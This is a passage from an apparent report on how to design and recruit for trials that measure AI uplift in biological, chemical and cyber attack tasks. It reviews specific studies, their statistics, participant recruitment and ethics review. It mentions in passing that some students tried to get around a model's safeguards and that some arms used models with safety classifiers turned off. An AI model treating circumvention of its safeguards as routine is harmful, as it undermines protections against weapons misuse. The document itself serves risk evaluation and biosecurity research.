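OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with something close to stratified recruitment. The trial tested GPT-4, which later models have far surpassed, so its results are mainly of historical interest. OpenAI enrolled 50 experts with biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone completed five written research tasks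 on the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers from 1 to 10.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing many outcomes. Because each group had its own control arm, a reader can recalculate the average gain for any mix of experts and students. It would be 0.31 points if experts made 10 percent of attempts and 0.82 if they made 90 percent.

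But the groups differed in more than skill. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its safeguards. By one count, about 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the experts'. About half the students used language models every day, but very few experts did. The experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge or from the less restricted model, and the students' greater familiarity with chatbots may have narrowed the gap.

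The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI drew no strong conclusions about undergraduates in general. The trial can inform profiles of PhD-level attackers who have an unrestricted model as capable as GPT-4, and of people with some biology training who rely on a public chatbot. For both profiles, it covers only finding and writing down information.

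### Novices in the laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues measured laboratory work directly. It limited participants to two weeks of prior hands-on experience but did not limit their coursework. Half of the 153 participants came from biological fields, a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. The sample therefore mixed people who knew some theory with complete beginners.

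Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, worked without human guidance and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI arm used leading models from three companies with the safety classifiers turned off. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a type of virus widely used in research. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three.

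Because there were so few completions, the trial provides more information about novices' starting ability than about AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about −9 to 6 percentage points, which is good evidence against a large absolute gain for similar novices. In relative terms, however, the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent. A trial of the same size would have had about a 68 percent chance of detecting the same doubling in a group where half the people succeed without AI.

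In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, explains that it deliberately made conditions very challenging for novices. Few people can complete a hard task without help, which leaves room for AI to improve the result. But recruits far below the threshold are weak at several tasks, so help with one does little for them, as in the five-stage example.

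Participants did better at cell culture than at cloning. Without AI, 55 percent succeeded at cell culture, but even with AI only 12 of 77 succeeded at cloning. People who had already learned cloning but not cell culture might have been much closer to completing the core sequence, but the entry rule excluded them.

The low completion rate is still useful to anyone building an attacker model. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. Those surveyed predicted a completion rate without AI that was nearly twice the actual rate, so an attacker model based on their forecast would have overstated novices' success. In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates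 AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors argues that a measured baseline for novices will make later trials easier to interpret.

Twenty-five participants in the trial dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Among the 128 who stayed, 80 percent of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5 percent of the internet-only arm, a statistically significant difference. Because they persisted, these participants may better represent a determined attacker. However, this comparison is less reliable than the main one because AI may have affected who stayed, even though 64 people remained in each arm.

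Participants' skill with AI also limits which profiles the trial can inform. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, but 40 percent of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though photographs can help a model diagnose problems in an experiment. The results therefore apply best to novices with modest AI skills. Using the models more didn't seem to make up for limited skill, since heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

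The ten-person pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues had nearly the opposite problem. The second day of the three-day procedure was the main obstacle. One of the four people who reached it without AI completed it, compared with three of five with AI. With help from staff and a second attempt, most participants in both groups eventually finished. The count for the group without AI is uncertain, because the paper reports one more success on the second attempt, which would make two, but gives the total as three.

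Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to separate the groups, but they caution that the help from staff makes this conclusion less certain. The pilot provides very imprecise evidence, and only for a profile of untrained people doing a common procedure.

### Whether better models move the threshold

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, completing cloning was the only one of the 22 steps at which the AI arm did worse than the internet-only arm. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organization RAND that used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out why.

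Before starting the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right DNA pieces from a set and a suitable method for joining them. Sixty people in the AI arm got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could still have succeeded at the bench, 12 did.

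The success rate for the hands-on step could therefore be as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed the hands-on step anyway. Those people were probably less able on average, which would make 41 percent too high for the whole group.

If better advice had given all 60 the right design and, optimistically, 41 percent had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed cloning instead of 12. Four of the 12 also completed the other two core tasks. At the same rate, about eight of the 25 would have completed the whole sequence, or 11 percent of the AI arm instead of 5 percent. Fixing the design errors might have doubled the completion rate, but most novices would still have failed.

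Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written prompts better. A larger uplift for novices is therefore plausible, but this evidence is only about the models' advice, so another trial would need to test it. A larger uplift could change which profiles are near the threshold.

In the five-stage attack chain described earlier, adding 0.1 to the chance of success at each stage helps skilled people most. A much better model might instead bring everyone up to the same level:

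| Success rate at each stage without AI | Gain in completion if AI adds 0.1 at each stage | Gain in completion if AI brings each stage to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 points | 33 points |
| 0.5 | 4.7 points | 30 points |
| 0.8 | 26 points | 0 points |

In the last column, the least skilled people gain the most, but only if the model replaces their skill at every stage, including the physical ones. Suppose it can only raise the two design stages to 0.95 and the three hands-on stages don't change. People who start at 0.2 then gain 0.7 percentage points, those at 0.5 gain 8 and those at 0.8 gain 13. The gain peaks for people who start at about 0.74. Under these assumptions, better design advice helps partly trained people considerably but does little for people who nearly always fail at the bench.

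The reanalysis suggests that novices' hands-on skill may be closer to the middle of this range than the original result implied. A team repeating the trial with newer models should keep a stratum of untrained people and add one of partly trained people, using the same tasks and definitions each time. If the threshold is moving, uplift should rise in one stratum before the other.

### Different people on different tasks

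Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups and classed both as biology novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet-only conditions. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and Python experience did longer coding tasks. Most did a single task, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to work with or without AI.

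Across both groups, AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The reported figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The effect is large, but the design can't show whether a technical background changes it, because the two groups did different tasks.

Within the technical group, uplift varied widely by task. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.17 without AI to 0.78 with it. On another, it was slightly lower with AI, 0.53 compared with 0.58, probably because participants had already been given the key scientific paper, which left AI less to add. A difference between the two groups could therefore easily have come from the tasks alone. Having both groups answer some of the written questions would have allowed a direct comparison.

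Having only ten participants also limits how well the results generalize to other people. Alternating conditions lets researchers compare each person with themselves, which removes stable differences in ability but not differences in how much people benefit from AI. If individuals' uplift typically varied by 10 percentage points around the average, the estimate for people of this kind would have a standard error of at least 3.2 points, however many questions each person answered.

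The study also included experts, but only as a benchmark, and they answered questions without AI in 15 to 30 minutes each. Novices with AI outscored them on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. Because no experts used AI, the study provides a baseline success rate for experts but no estimate of their uplift. The trial is relevant to modeled attackers who have little biology training, plenty of time and several AI models, but only for their work at a computer.

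### Floors and ceilings

Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of education for each type of weapon, on the view described earlier that untrained people pose little risk and skilled people don't need the help. The rules and the number of participants were as follows:

| Domain | Minimum | Maximum | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience | 137 |
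| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject | An unfinished major or minor in the field, or equivalent experience | 139 |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | An unfinished major in physics or a related field, including radiation or nuclear coursework | 120 |
| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science | 135 |

These numbers add up to 531, whereas the text of the paper gives 527. The difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

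Minimum and maximum skill requirements restrict the sample to one band of skill, but they don't stratify it. The biology band runs from people who took one suitable advanced course in high school to people about to finish a biology degree. Gupta and colleagues set no quotas within the band, so the mix depended on who signed up. If AI helps people near the top of the band more than those near the bottom, the average effect would change with that mix. An analyst could split the sample by coursework afterwards, but some groups might be very small. Reweighting can't extend the results to people outside the band, because the trial included none.

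The word "novice" also covers quite different people in different trials:

| Applicant | Hong and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues, biological domain |
|---|---|---|
| Biology graduate who has never done the relevant laboratory work | Eligible | Excluded |
| Biology student who has passed a cell biology course and practiced cloning for a month | Excluded | Eligible |
| Philosophy student who has taken no biology | Eligible | Excluded |

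An attacker model that simply lists "novices" wouldn't tell a reader which of these trials applies.

Participants wrote attack plans in one of three groups. One group had only the internet, another had AI from the start, and the third planned without AI on the first day and revised with AI on the second. Each plan's scores came from four to six ratings by technical and operational experts who didn't know whether AI had helped. The trial compared plans written with AI to plans written without it, and revised plans to the same people's first versions.

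To count as material uplift, the improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant and equal at least 10 percent of the scoring range in both comparisons. Only the radiological domain met this standard. Gupta and colleagues then added safeguards and report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it.

No one spent the second day revising a plan without AI, so some of the improvement in the second comparison could have come from four more hours of work. Requiring an effect in the first comparison as well protects against this, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. A true gain of exactly 10 percent of the range would fall short on a given measure about half the time in each comparison, because an estimate is as likely to land below the true value as above it. The results for the other three domains therefore don't show that AI gave no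 help.

It's also unclear how much of the contrast between domains comes from the model. Gupta and colleagues assigned people to domains partly by what they had studied, so those writing radiological plans had taken a course that covered radiation, while those writing nuclear plans needed no relevant course. The expert graders also differed between domains, as did the tasks, so people and tasks changed together, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The trial can inform profiles of people with limited formal training, but only on their ability to plan, and separately for each domain.

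### Developers' trials of novices and experts

AI companies report some of their own trials in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. These trials tend to be small. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 experts in three arms, which found no significant uplift, and a laboratory trial with eight people, which found no evidence of it. They also list a 2025 trial with eight to ten people per condition. Participants using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without AI, and those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's trials of its Claude 4 models as tests of novices.

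More recent trials include highly trained people. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that PhD-level participants scored 1.97 times as high with AI as with the internet alone on a task about reconstructing a virus. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial of 33 PhD-level biologists who wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference, but graders did not consider even the best plan fully viable.

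These trials cover an attacker profile that novice-only trials leave out. They don't show whether experts benefit more than novices, because the models and tasks differ between trials. Comparing ratios is especially misleading because they depend on the starting score. The biologists' gain of 0.27, for example, is a ratio of only 1.7. A company could find out whether experts benefit more by giving both groups the same model and tasks.

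Small samples also make it hard to divide participants by skill. An earlier RAND exercise, which Gupta and colleagues summarize, randomly assigned 15 teams of several types to plan biological attacks with or without a language model and found no significant difference. Randomizing whole teams reflects that some attackers work in groups, but each team then counts as one unit. If five of the 15 had been expert teams, an even split would have put only two or three in each arm.

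### Skill tiers in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity trials have compared skill levels more directly. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a randomized trial that the UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned to study attackers below expert level. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants in several skill tiers attempted cybersecurity challenges, about half of them with AI. Most of the uplift measured in each tier was not statistically significant.

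This design comes closer than most of the biology trials to what an attacker model requires, because it included people at different skill levels. But dividing 157 people into tiers leaves wide margins of error. Three equal tiers, for instance, would each have about 26 people per arm. At success rates near 50 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for one tier's uplift would extend about 27 percentage points in either direction.

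*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) also reports that participants almost never succeeded at the harder challenges, even with AI. The core sequence in the trial by Hong and colleagues had the same problem, with almost everyone failing in both arms.

In this follow-up for RAND, Sperisen and colleagues compared people's performance with that of AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own. They conclude that the agents available in April 2026 make offensive cyber capabilities accessible to many more people, including those without special expertise. This resembles the case in which AI brings everyone up to the same level, because the least skilled person has the most to gain if an agent does nearly all the work.

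However, comparing agents with people doesn't measure how well people do when they use agents. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often outscored novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Users could also lower an agent's success rate by giving it the wrong goal or stopping it too early. A new trial would need to give agents to people in several skill tiers and measure how much their skill still affected the results. Those results may not apply to biology, where an agent without access to a laboratory can't do the physical work.

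*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 participants in capture-the-flag, a type of competition in which contestants solve security puzzles. It classified them separately by hacking expertise and AI expertise. By hacking expertise, 12 had none, 10 were novices, 16 were intermediate and three were experts. If experts made up 30 percent of an attacker model, each of the three would need a weight of about 4.1, so one unusual expert could noticeably change the result. Classifying people by both traits creates 16 combinations, with an average of fewer than three people in each.

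Meta also compared novices and experts when it evaluated its Llama 3 models. Participants attempted hacking challenges with help from a model, and Meta found no significant uplift, though novices benefited marginally. Success rates varied so much between people that the study could have detected only large effects.

### Group sizes and attacker models

No published uplift trial appears to have used an attacker model to set the sizes of its skill groups. OpenAI chose equal numbers of experts and students. Zhang and colleagues divided people by the programming skills the tasks required. Hong and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues based their entry rules on particular types of attacker, but neither assigned places according to how many attempts people at each skill level might make. RAND's tiers separate skill levels, which is a necessary step, but nothing indicates that the tier sizes reflect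 each level's share of attempts.

The trials are still valid. Hong and colleagues wanted to know about novices, so a sample of novices was appropriate. But their result may differ from the average effect on attackers. Suppose novices make 40 percent of attempts and the trial's point estimate of −1.4 percentage points is correct for them. The average effect is 5.4 points if AI adds 10 points for everyone else, and 17.4 if it adds 30. The trial data can't be used to tell which case is correct because the trial included no one from the other 60 percent.

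Researchers can't fill the gap by averaging the effects on novices in one trial and experts in another, because the result would have no clear meaning. Completing laboratory tasks, scoring well on written plans and answering questions correctly are different outcomes, and most of the trials used different AI models. To combine the groups, researchers need at least one shared task and outcome, the same model and the same version of its safeguards.

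A future trial could build on existing work by recruiting participants in the same proportions as the modeled attackers. In the invented attacker model used earlier, novices make 30 percent of attempts, partly trained people 40 percent and experienced people 30 percent, so a laboratory trial of 153 people would enroll about 46, 61 and 46 from these groups. Everyone would attempt the same tasks, with enough separately scored steps to detect progress by beginners and enough difficulty to challenge experienced participants. METR argues that work on trials of experts should begin now, but expects them to be substantially harder to run, partly because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices.

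## Whether the required participants can be recruited

A plan for 45 experienced laboratory workers is useful only if the team can recruit that many. Two large recruitment drives give some idea of how many people a team must approach, although both sought people with little training.

### Two recruitment drives

Gupta and colleagues advertised through professors, subject experts, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media. They invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered and filled in a survey about their degrees, coursework and use of language models. Staff checked every registrant by hand against the entry rules. This process yielded 527 usable "red teams", the study's term for individual participants.

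About 29 percent of the people invited registered, and about 26 percent of those who registered ended up in the data, for an overall yield of 7.5 percent. The drop after registration probably has several causes. Some registrants had too much or too little training, and others may have missed their session or written an unusable plan. The team may also have had more suitable people than it needed. The yield is good enough for rough planning, but it doesn't measure how many people were eligible.

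Hong and colleagues asked for much more of each person's time. Applicants had to be free for all 39 of the trial's four-hour sessions, held on weekdays in summer. They were recruited through universities in the Boston area, social media, recruitment platforms, and community events. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol. The trial enrolled 153 people against a target of 160, so a team can fill a long laboratory trial with novices in a city with many students.

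Of the 153 participants, 128 (84 percent) met the attendance standard by attending at least 35 sessions or finishing all the tasks early. Average attendance was 37 sessions. If that average covers everyone, the 25 who fell short averaged roughly 27, so a participant who drops out late can cost nearly as much as one who stays.

Laboratory trials are expensive mainly because they last so long. If all 153 people attended in full, they would spend nearly 24,000 hours in total, which is about $600,000 in wages at an assumed $25 an hour, before bonuses, staff or equipment. The planning sessions run by Gupta and colleagues took about 3,900 hours in total, with more than three times as many people.

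### Why experienced people are scarce

The schedule in the Boston trial suited students. Sessions ran from 8 a.m. to noon or from 1 to 5 p.m., so a laboratory technician with a full-time job would have had to miss half of every workday for two months. Only 22 participants reported a bachelor's or master's degree, and none reported a doctorate, although the rules would have admitted a physicist with a PhD who had never grown cells.

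Practitioners in other fields have the same difficulty. One whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students to study AI in legal work because practicing lawyers' time cost too much. Others chose smaller, more carefully selected samples, which were less likely to drop out but also less representative. Busy specialists were hard to recruit even for the interview study. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 practitioners for a single interview of about an hour, and 16 took part. Presumably far fewer would agree to two months of laboratory work.

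A trial also needs experts to grade the results. Gupta and colleagues used 67 experts to rate about 700 plans. Someone who has studied the grading guidelines can't take part as a participant, so in a narrow field, recruiting graders leaves fewer people for the experienced stratum.

The team can ask participants for less time. A six-hour planning task fits into a Saturday. In a laboratory trial, the team could promise full pay to anyone who finishes early, which would most help experienced people because they are likely to finish soonest. It could also test its instructions on AI agents before a pilot uses up scarce volunteers, as one of the practitioners suggested, though this wouldn't show whether a person can manage the physical work.

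Another suggestion was to study companies that introduce AI in phases, comparing staff who have it with staff who don't yet. This would reach skilled workers without recruiting them individually. But it would measure their ordinary work, which may be a poor substitute for the tasks in an attack.

### Participants who know each other

An employer can supply twenty trained people at once, but *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that participants who come from the same organization or already know each other may help one another when the study is trying to measure individual performance. In a shared laboratory, one person's contaminated equipment can also ruin other people's samples. *STREAM (ChemBio)* separately cautions that AI company staff and people with security clearances may be unusually capable.

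The experienced stratum is the most exposed to this, since specialists in one city have often trained in the same few laboratories. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the participants without AI get advice secondhand from colleagues who have it, and that this advice is worth a fraction $r$ of having AI themselves. Then

$$\text{measured uplift} = \text{true uplift} \times (1 - qr)$$

If 40 percent of the control group get advice that helps them half as much as direct access would, a true uplift of 15 points will be measured as 12. If only experienced participants get such advice, AI will also look less useful to them than to novices.

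Hong and colleagues kept the two arms in separate rooms and blocked email and messaging on the study's devices. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only arm still reported occasionally using AI to help them study. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested staggering schedules, recruiting from scattered places, and letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules.

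A cap on the number of participants from each laboratory would be simple to add. With a cap of three, 57 experienced participants would have to come from at least 19 laboratories. Assigning each laboratory's members to the same arm would also limit the exchange of advice between arms, but the trial would then need more people, because colleagues tend to perform alike.

### Uneven skill with AI

Recruiting by skill with AI as well as laboratory experience makes the rarest groups even rarer. If a tenth of suitable volunteers are experienced in the laboratory and a third of those are good at using chatbots, one suitable volunteer in 30 is both.

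Practitioners suggested several remedies to Paskov and colleagues. Screening applicants for AI skill lets a team match the attacker model but shrinks the pool of eligible participants. Balancing the arms on prior AI experience leaves the sample's overall mix of experience unchanged. Adjusting for AI skill in the analysis works only if there are enough participants at each skill level.

Training participants to prompt well is the easiest remedy, but it changes the population that the trial describes. If the attacker model assumes that half the attackers prompt badly, a sample in which everyone has taken a course no longer matches it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that most of its interviewees wanted participants to have training or prior familiarity when a study tests the most a model could do, and it suggests training both arms. If only the AI arm is trained, its participants may learn some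 biology along with the prompting advice.

To estimate uplift across the whole attacker model, it seems better to test AI skill first, keep the training short, and report results by starting skill level. The test scores also go out of date. One interviewee argued that a person who gets little from AI today might succeed after six months of learning to use it, so a team that screens applicants long before the trial should test them again.

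### From completions back to invitations

The three-stratum example requires 150 people to finish the trial. Suppose that 20 percent of enrollees drop out, slightly more than the 16 percent who missed the attendance standard in the Boston trial, and that invitations have the same 7.5 percent yield as those of Gupta and colleagues.

If experience didn't matter, 150 completions would require 188 people to enroll, about 710 to register and about 2,500 invitations. Filling each stratum takes many more:

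| | Novices | Partly trained | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions needed | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Enrolled, with an assumed 20% dropout | 57 | 75 | 57 |
| Share of suitable volunteers (invented) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Invitations needed to fill this stratum | 1,100 | 5,000 | 7,600 |

The same invitations recruit all three types of participant, so the number of invitations needed is the largest figure in the last row, 7,600. That is about three times the number needed without strata and slightly more than Gupta and colleagues sent. Sending that many would produce about 400 suitable novices for 57 places, and staff would have to screen around 2,200 registrants.

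Even then, the team would have only about a 65 percent chance of getting 45 experienced completers, because the number who drop out varies by chance. Enrolling 63 people instead of 57 would raise that chance to about 95 percent, but would increase the number of invitations needed to 8,400. If experienced people were half as likely to accept as assumed and 40 percent of them dropped out, the team would need about 20,000 invitations to get 45 completers on average.

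Contacting experienced people directly would take far fewer invitations, about 760 to recruit 57 people at the same 7.5 percent yield. But that yield comes from sessions lasting a day or two. If a tenth as many would commit to eight weeks in a laboratory, the team would again need to contact 7,600 people, all experienced and within commuting distance. Few cities are likely to have that many. A short planning trial could probably fill an experienced stratum at one site, but a long laboratory trial might need several sites or a smaller stratum.

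### When some strata lose more people

A trial can start with the right proportions and finish with the wrong ones. Suppose it enrolls 200 people according to the attacker model, and experienced people are the most likely to leave:

| | Novices | Partly trained | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 60 (30%) | 80 (40%) | 60 (30%) |
| Assumed dropout | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| Completed | 54 (36%) | 64 (42%) | 33 (22%) |

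The total is on target at 151, but the experienced share has fallen from 30 to 22 percent. If people leave for reasons unrelated to their performance, reweighting the completers still recovers the target effect of 14 points, and the standard error is only slightly larger, at 7.1 points compared with 6.8 for the planned sample. A team that expected these dropout rates could also enroll 50, 75 and 82 people and finish with the planned numbers.

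The larger problem is how to count the people who leave. Many trials, including the one by Hong and colleagues, count them as failures in the main analysis. This preserves the randomized comparison and the enrolled proportions. But in the example it lowers the estimated target effect from 14 points to 10.2, even if dropout is the same in both arms, because nobody who left can show any benefit from AI.

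Counting dropouts as failed attackers would be correct if attackers gave up at the same rates as volunteers. A participant who quits after a month of failed experiments may resemble an attacker who gives up, but one who leaves for a new job probably doesn't. Teams should therefore ask people why they are leaving and report the effect twice, once assuming that attackers would also have quit and once assuming that they would have continued.

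There is little evidence that more qualified people drop out more often. In the Boston trial, 20 of the 22 people with a bachelor's or master's degree met the attendance standard, compared with 17 of the 22 whose highest qualification was from high school. The difference could easily be due to chance. All of these people had agreed in advance to attend the whole study, so people with demanding jobs probably didn't apply, and dropout figures don't count them.

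### When a stratum stays unfilled

Suppose enrollment has been open for six weeks and the team has its 45 novices and 60 partly trained people, but only 15 of the 45 experienced people it wants. To keep the comparison simple, assume nobody drops out. The main choices are:

| Response | Standard error of the target effect | Extra time | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend enrollment to 45 experienced people | 6.8 points | 12 weeks at the same rate | The model may be out of date |
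| Extend enrollment to 30 | 7.4 points | 6 weeks | A smaller version of the same risk |
| Raise pay | 6.8 points if it fills the stratum | Perhaps a few weeks | Wages, and false claims of experience |
| Add sites | 6.8 points if they fill the stratum | Probably months | Equipment, staff and differences between sites |
| Merge the top two strata | 7.7 points | None | Bias if AI helps the two groups differently |
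| Accept larger weights | 9.2 points | None | A few people have a large influence |

Enrolling more experienced people has diminishing returns. Going from 15 to 30 cuts the standard error by 1.8 points, while going from 30 to 45 cuts it by only another 0.6. A team could reasonably stop at 30 and give each participant somewhat more weight.

Delay is a problem because AI models change quickly. Participants in the AI arm of the Boston trial got access to two new models partway through. If 30 of the 45 experienced people enrolled after a new model that added 10 points to everyone's uplift, that stratum's measured uplift would rise from 15 to 21.7 points. The overall estimate would be 16 points, although the true effect is 14 points for the old model and 24 for the new one. Keeping the old model available to late arrivals avoids this mixture, but the developer has to agree to keep it unchanged,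 and the result then applies to a model that people may have stopped using. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a public model had begun refusing more requests while the practitioner's team was still designing its study.

Raising pay is quicker if money keeps people away, but it won't help much if they can't leave their jobs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends hourly pay that suits participants' skill, with bonuses for milestones. At the assumed $25 an hour, doubling the wage for 45 experienced people would add about $175,000 to an eight-week trial. Pay must be the same in both arms. Higher pay for experience gives novices a reason to exaggerate theirs, so the team would need to verify it. Large bonuses may also tempt people without AI to use it secretly.

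Additional sites enlarge the pool and make it less likely that participants know each other. Each site needs laboratory space, staff and its own approvals, which may take longer than the trial. The team should assign people to arms separately at each site so that a difference in equipment doesn't look like an effect of AI. But if nearly all the experienced people are at one site, the team can't tell whether their uplift is due to their experience or to the site.

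Merging strata can be more accurate than reweighting. Combining the 60 partly trained and 15 experienced people gives the partly trained too much influence, which creates a bias of 0.16 times the difference between the two groups' uplifts. In the example, uplifts of 20 and 15 points produce a bias of only 0.8 points. Merging would give a smaller typical error than reweighting unless the two uplifts differed by more than about 30 points. But the trial would no longer report on experienced people separately. A compromise would be to use a statistical model that moves the experienced group's estimate partway toward the partly trained group's.

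Accepting larger weights avoids the bias from merging, but each of the 15 experienced people would have a weight of 2.4. Changing one of their results from failure to success would move the overall estimate by about 4 points, compared with 1.3 points if the stratum were full. Giving the 30 empty places to partly trained people would reduce the standard error only from 9.2 to 8.8 points.

A team whose results must inform a release decision within weeks should probably raise pay at once, set a firm date for closing enrollment, and then merge or reweight strata according to a rule written in advance. In a study of how skill changes the effect of AI, filling the experienced stratum matters more than speed, so a longer enrollment period with a fixed model is justified.

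Repeating trials makes recruitment harder. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that testing another model means recruiting a new group of people. Active Site wants to repeat its Boston trial as models improve and thinks the method could be extended to people such as PhD students. A standing list of screened volunteers, which could start with suitable applicants who didn't get a place, would shorten each new recruitment drive. Past participants are less useful, since eight weeks of practice may have moved a novice into the next stratum.

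## Ethical review and security screening of participants

A novice who learns enough in a trial to move up a skill stratum keeps that skill afterwards. This is harmless for nearly everyone, and often useful. But recruiting to match an attacker model means seeking people whose skills would make an attack more likely to succeed, then giving half of them an AI system that may further increase that likelihood.

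### Precision against risk

In the five-stage attack chain described earlier, suppose taking part permanently adds 0.02 to a person's chance of success at each stage. Someone who started at 0.2 per stage becomes only 0.02 percentage points more likely to complete the chain. For someone who started at 0.8, the increase is 4.3 points, over 200 times as much. Small gains in skill change near-threshold people's chance of completion, which makes these people useful to a trial but also makes the skill they retain dangerous.

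The risk also depends on how likely participants are to attempt an attack. If a trial enrolls 45 people who start at 0.8, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of later attempting an attack, the skill they gain adds about a one-in-500,000 chance of a successful one. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the added risk is about one in 500. Nobody knows these probabilities, but the risk is proportional to them, so who a team recruits can affect it far more than the number of people recruited.

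Some allocations sharpen the conflict. In the three-stratum example, the best design for estimating completion of the whole chain enrolled 114 experienced people instead of 45. That makes the estimate more precise, but if everyone learns the same amount, it also multiplies the risk from experienced participants by 2.5. A team could allow for this by adding expected harm to each participant's cost in the allocation formula:

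$$n_h \propto \frac{w_h\,g_h\,S_h}{\sqrt{c_h + \lambda r_h}}$$

Here $r_h$ is the expected harm from one participant in stratum $h$, and $\lambda$ converts it into money. The added risk then reduces the number of places given to a stratum, just as a higher recruitment cost would. Any value for $\lambda r_h$ would be a rough judgment, but omitting the term is the same as setting it to zero.

OpenAI made a similar but less formal tradeoff in its GPT-4 trial. It stopped at 100 participants partly out of concern about spreading dangerous information, and it acknowledged that a sample that small could detect only very large effects.

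The added risk may still be small compared with the existing risk. A trial's 150 participants would equal about 0.1 percent of the biology graduates American universities produce each year. OpenAI also concluded from participants' searches that detailed protocols for dangerous pathogens were easier to find online than it had expected. These comparisons are less reassuring for trials that use a model without its usual safeguards, since graduates don't normally have access to such a model.

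### Harm to participants and harm to others

Volunteers in the study by Gupta and colleagues wrote attack plans in the first person, as an imagined attacker, which some people would find distressing. The documents could also cause them legal trouble, because a first-person plan taken out of context looks like a statement of intent. In Britain, possessing a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offense unless the person has a reasonable excuse, such as academic research. A participant would probably have that defense but might need to show where the document came from. Researchers could reduce the legal risk by having people write in the third person, keeping all work on the study's own devices, and giving each participant a letter that explains the task.

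Stratified recruitment carries a particular risk of stigma. A spreadsheet that lists someone under "near-threshold attacker profile" could damage their career if it leaked, even if the label means only that they have worked in a laboratory for a few months. Using neutral labels such as "stratum B" avoids this and has no drawback. Code names and ID codes, which Hong and colleagues used to keep graders from learning who had used AI, also protect participants' privacy.

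The two main risks to people outside the trial are that a participant might misuse a retained skill and that the study's materials might leak, which could happen even if no participant is malicious. The study by Gupta and colleagues produced 6,829 conversations with the model and about 700 attack plans, which dozens of graders read. Participants also received a completed sample plan before they started. An attacker who stole these materials might learn more from them than any single volunteer learned from the trial.

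### What ethics review covers

In the United States, committees called institutional review boards assess research on people. The main regulation, the Common Rule, applies to research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities also apply it to other research, but an AI company that pays for its own trial often has no federal duty to seek review. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends submitting study plans to a review board regardless, particularly for laboratory work, where participants could be injured.

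Under the Common Rule, a review board must find that researchers have minimized the risks to participants, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that researchers select participants equitably. The board also checks consent, privacy and safety monitoring. These requirements address distress, legal exposure and stigma reasonably well.

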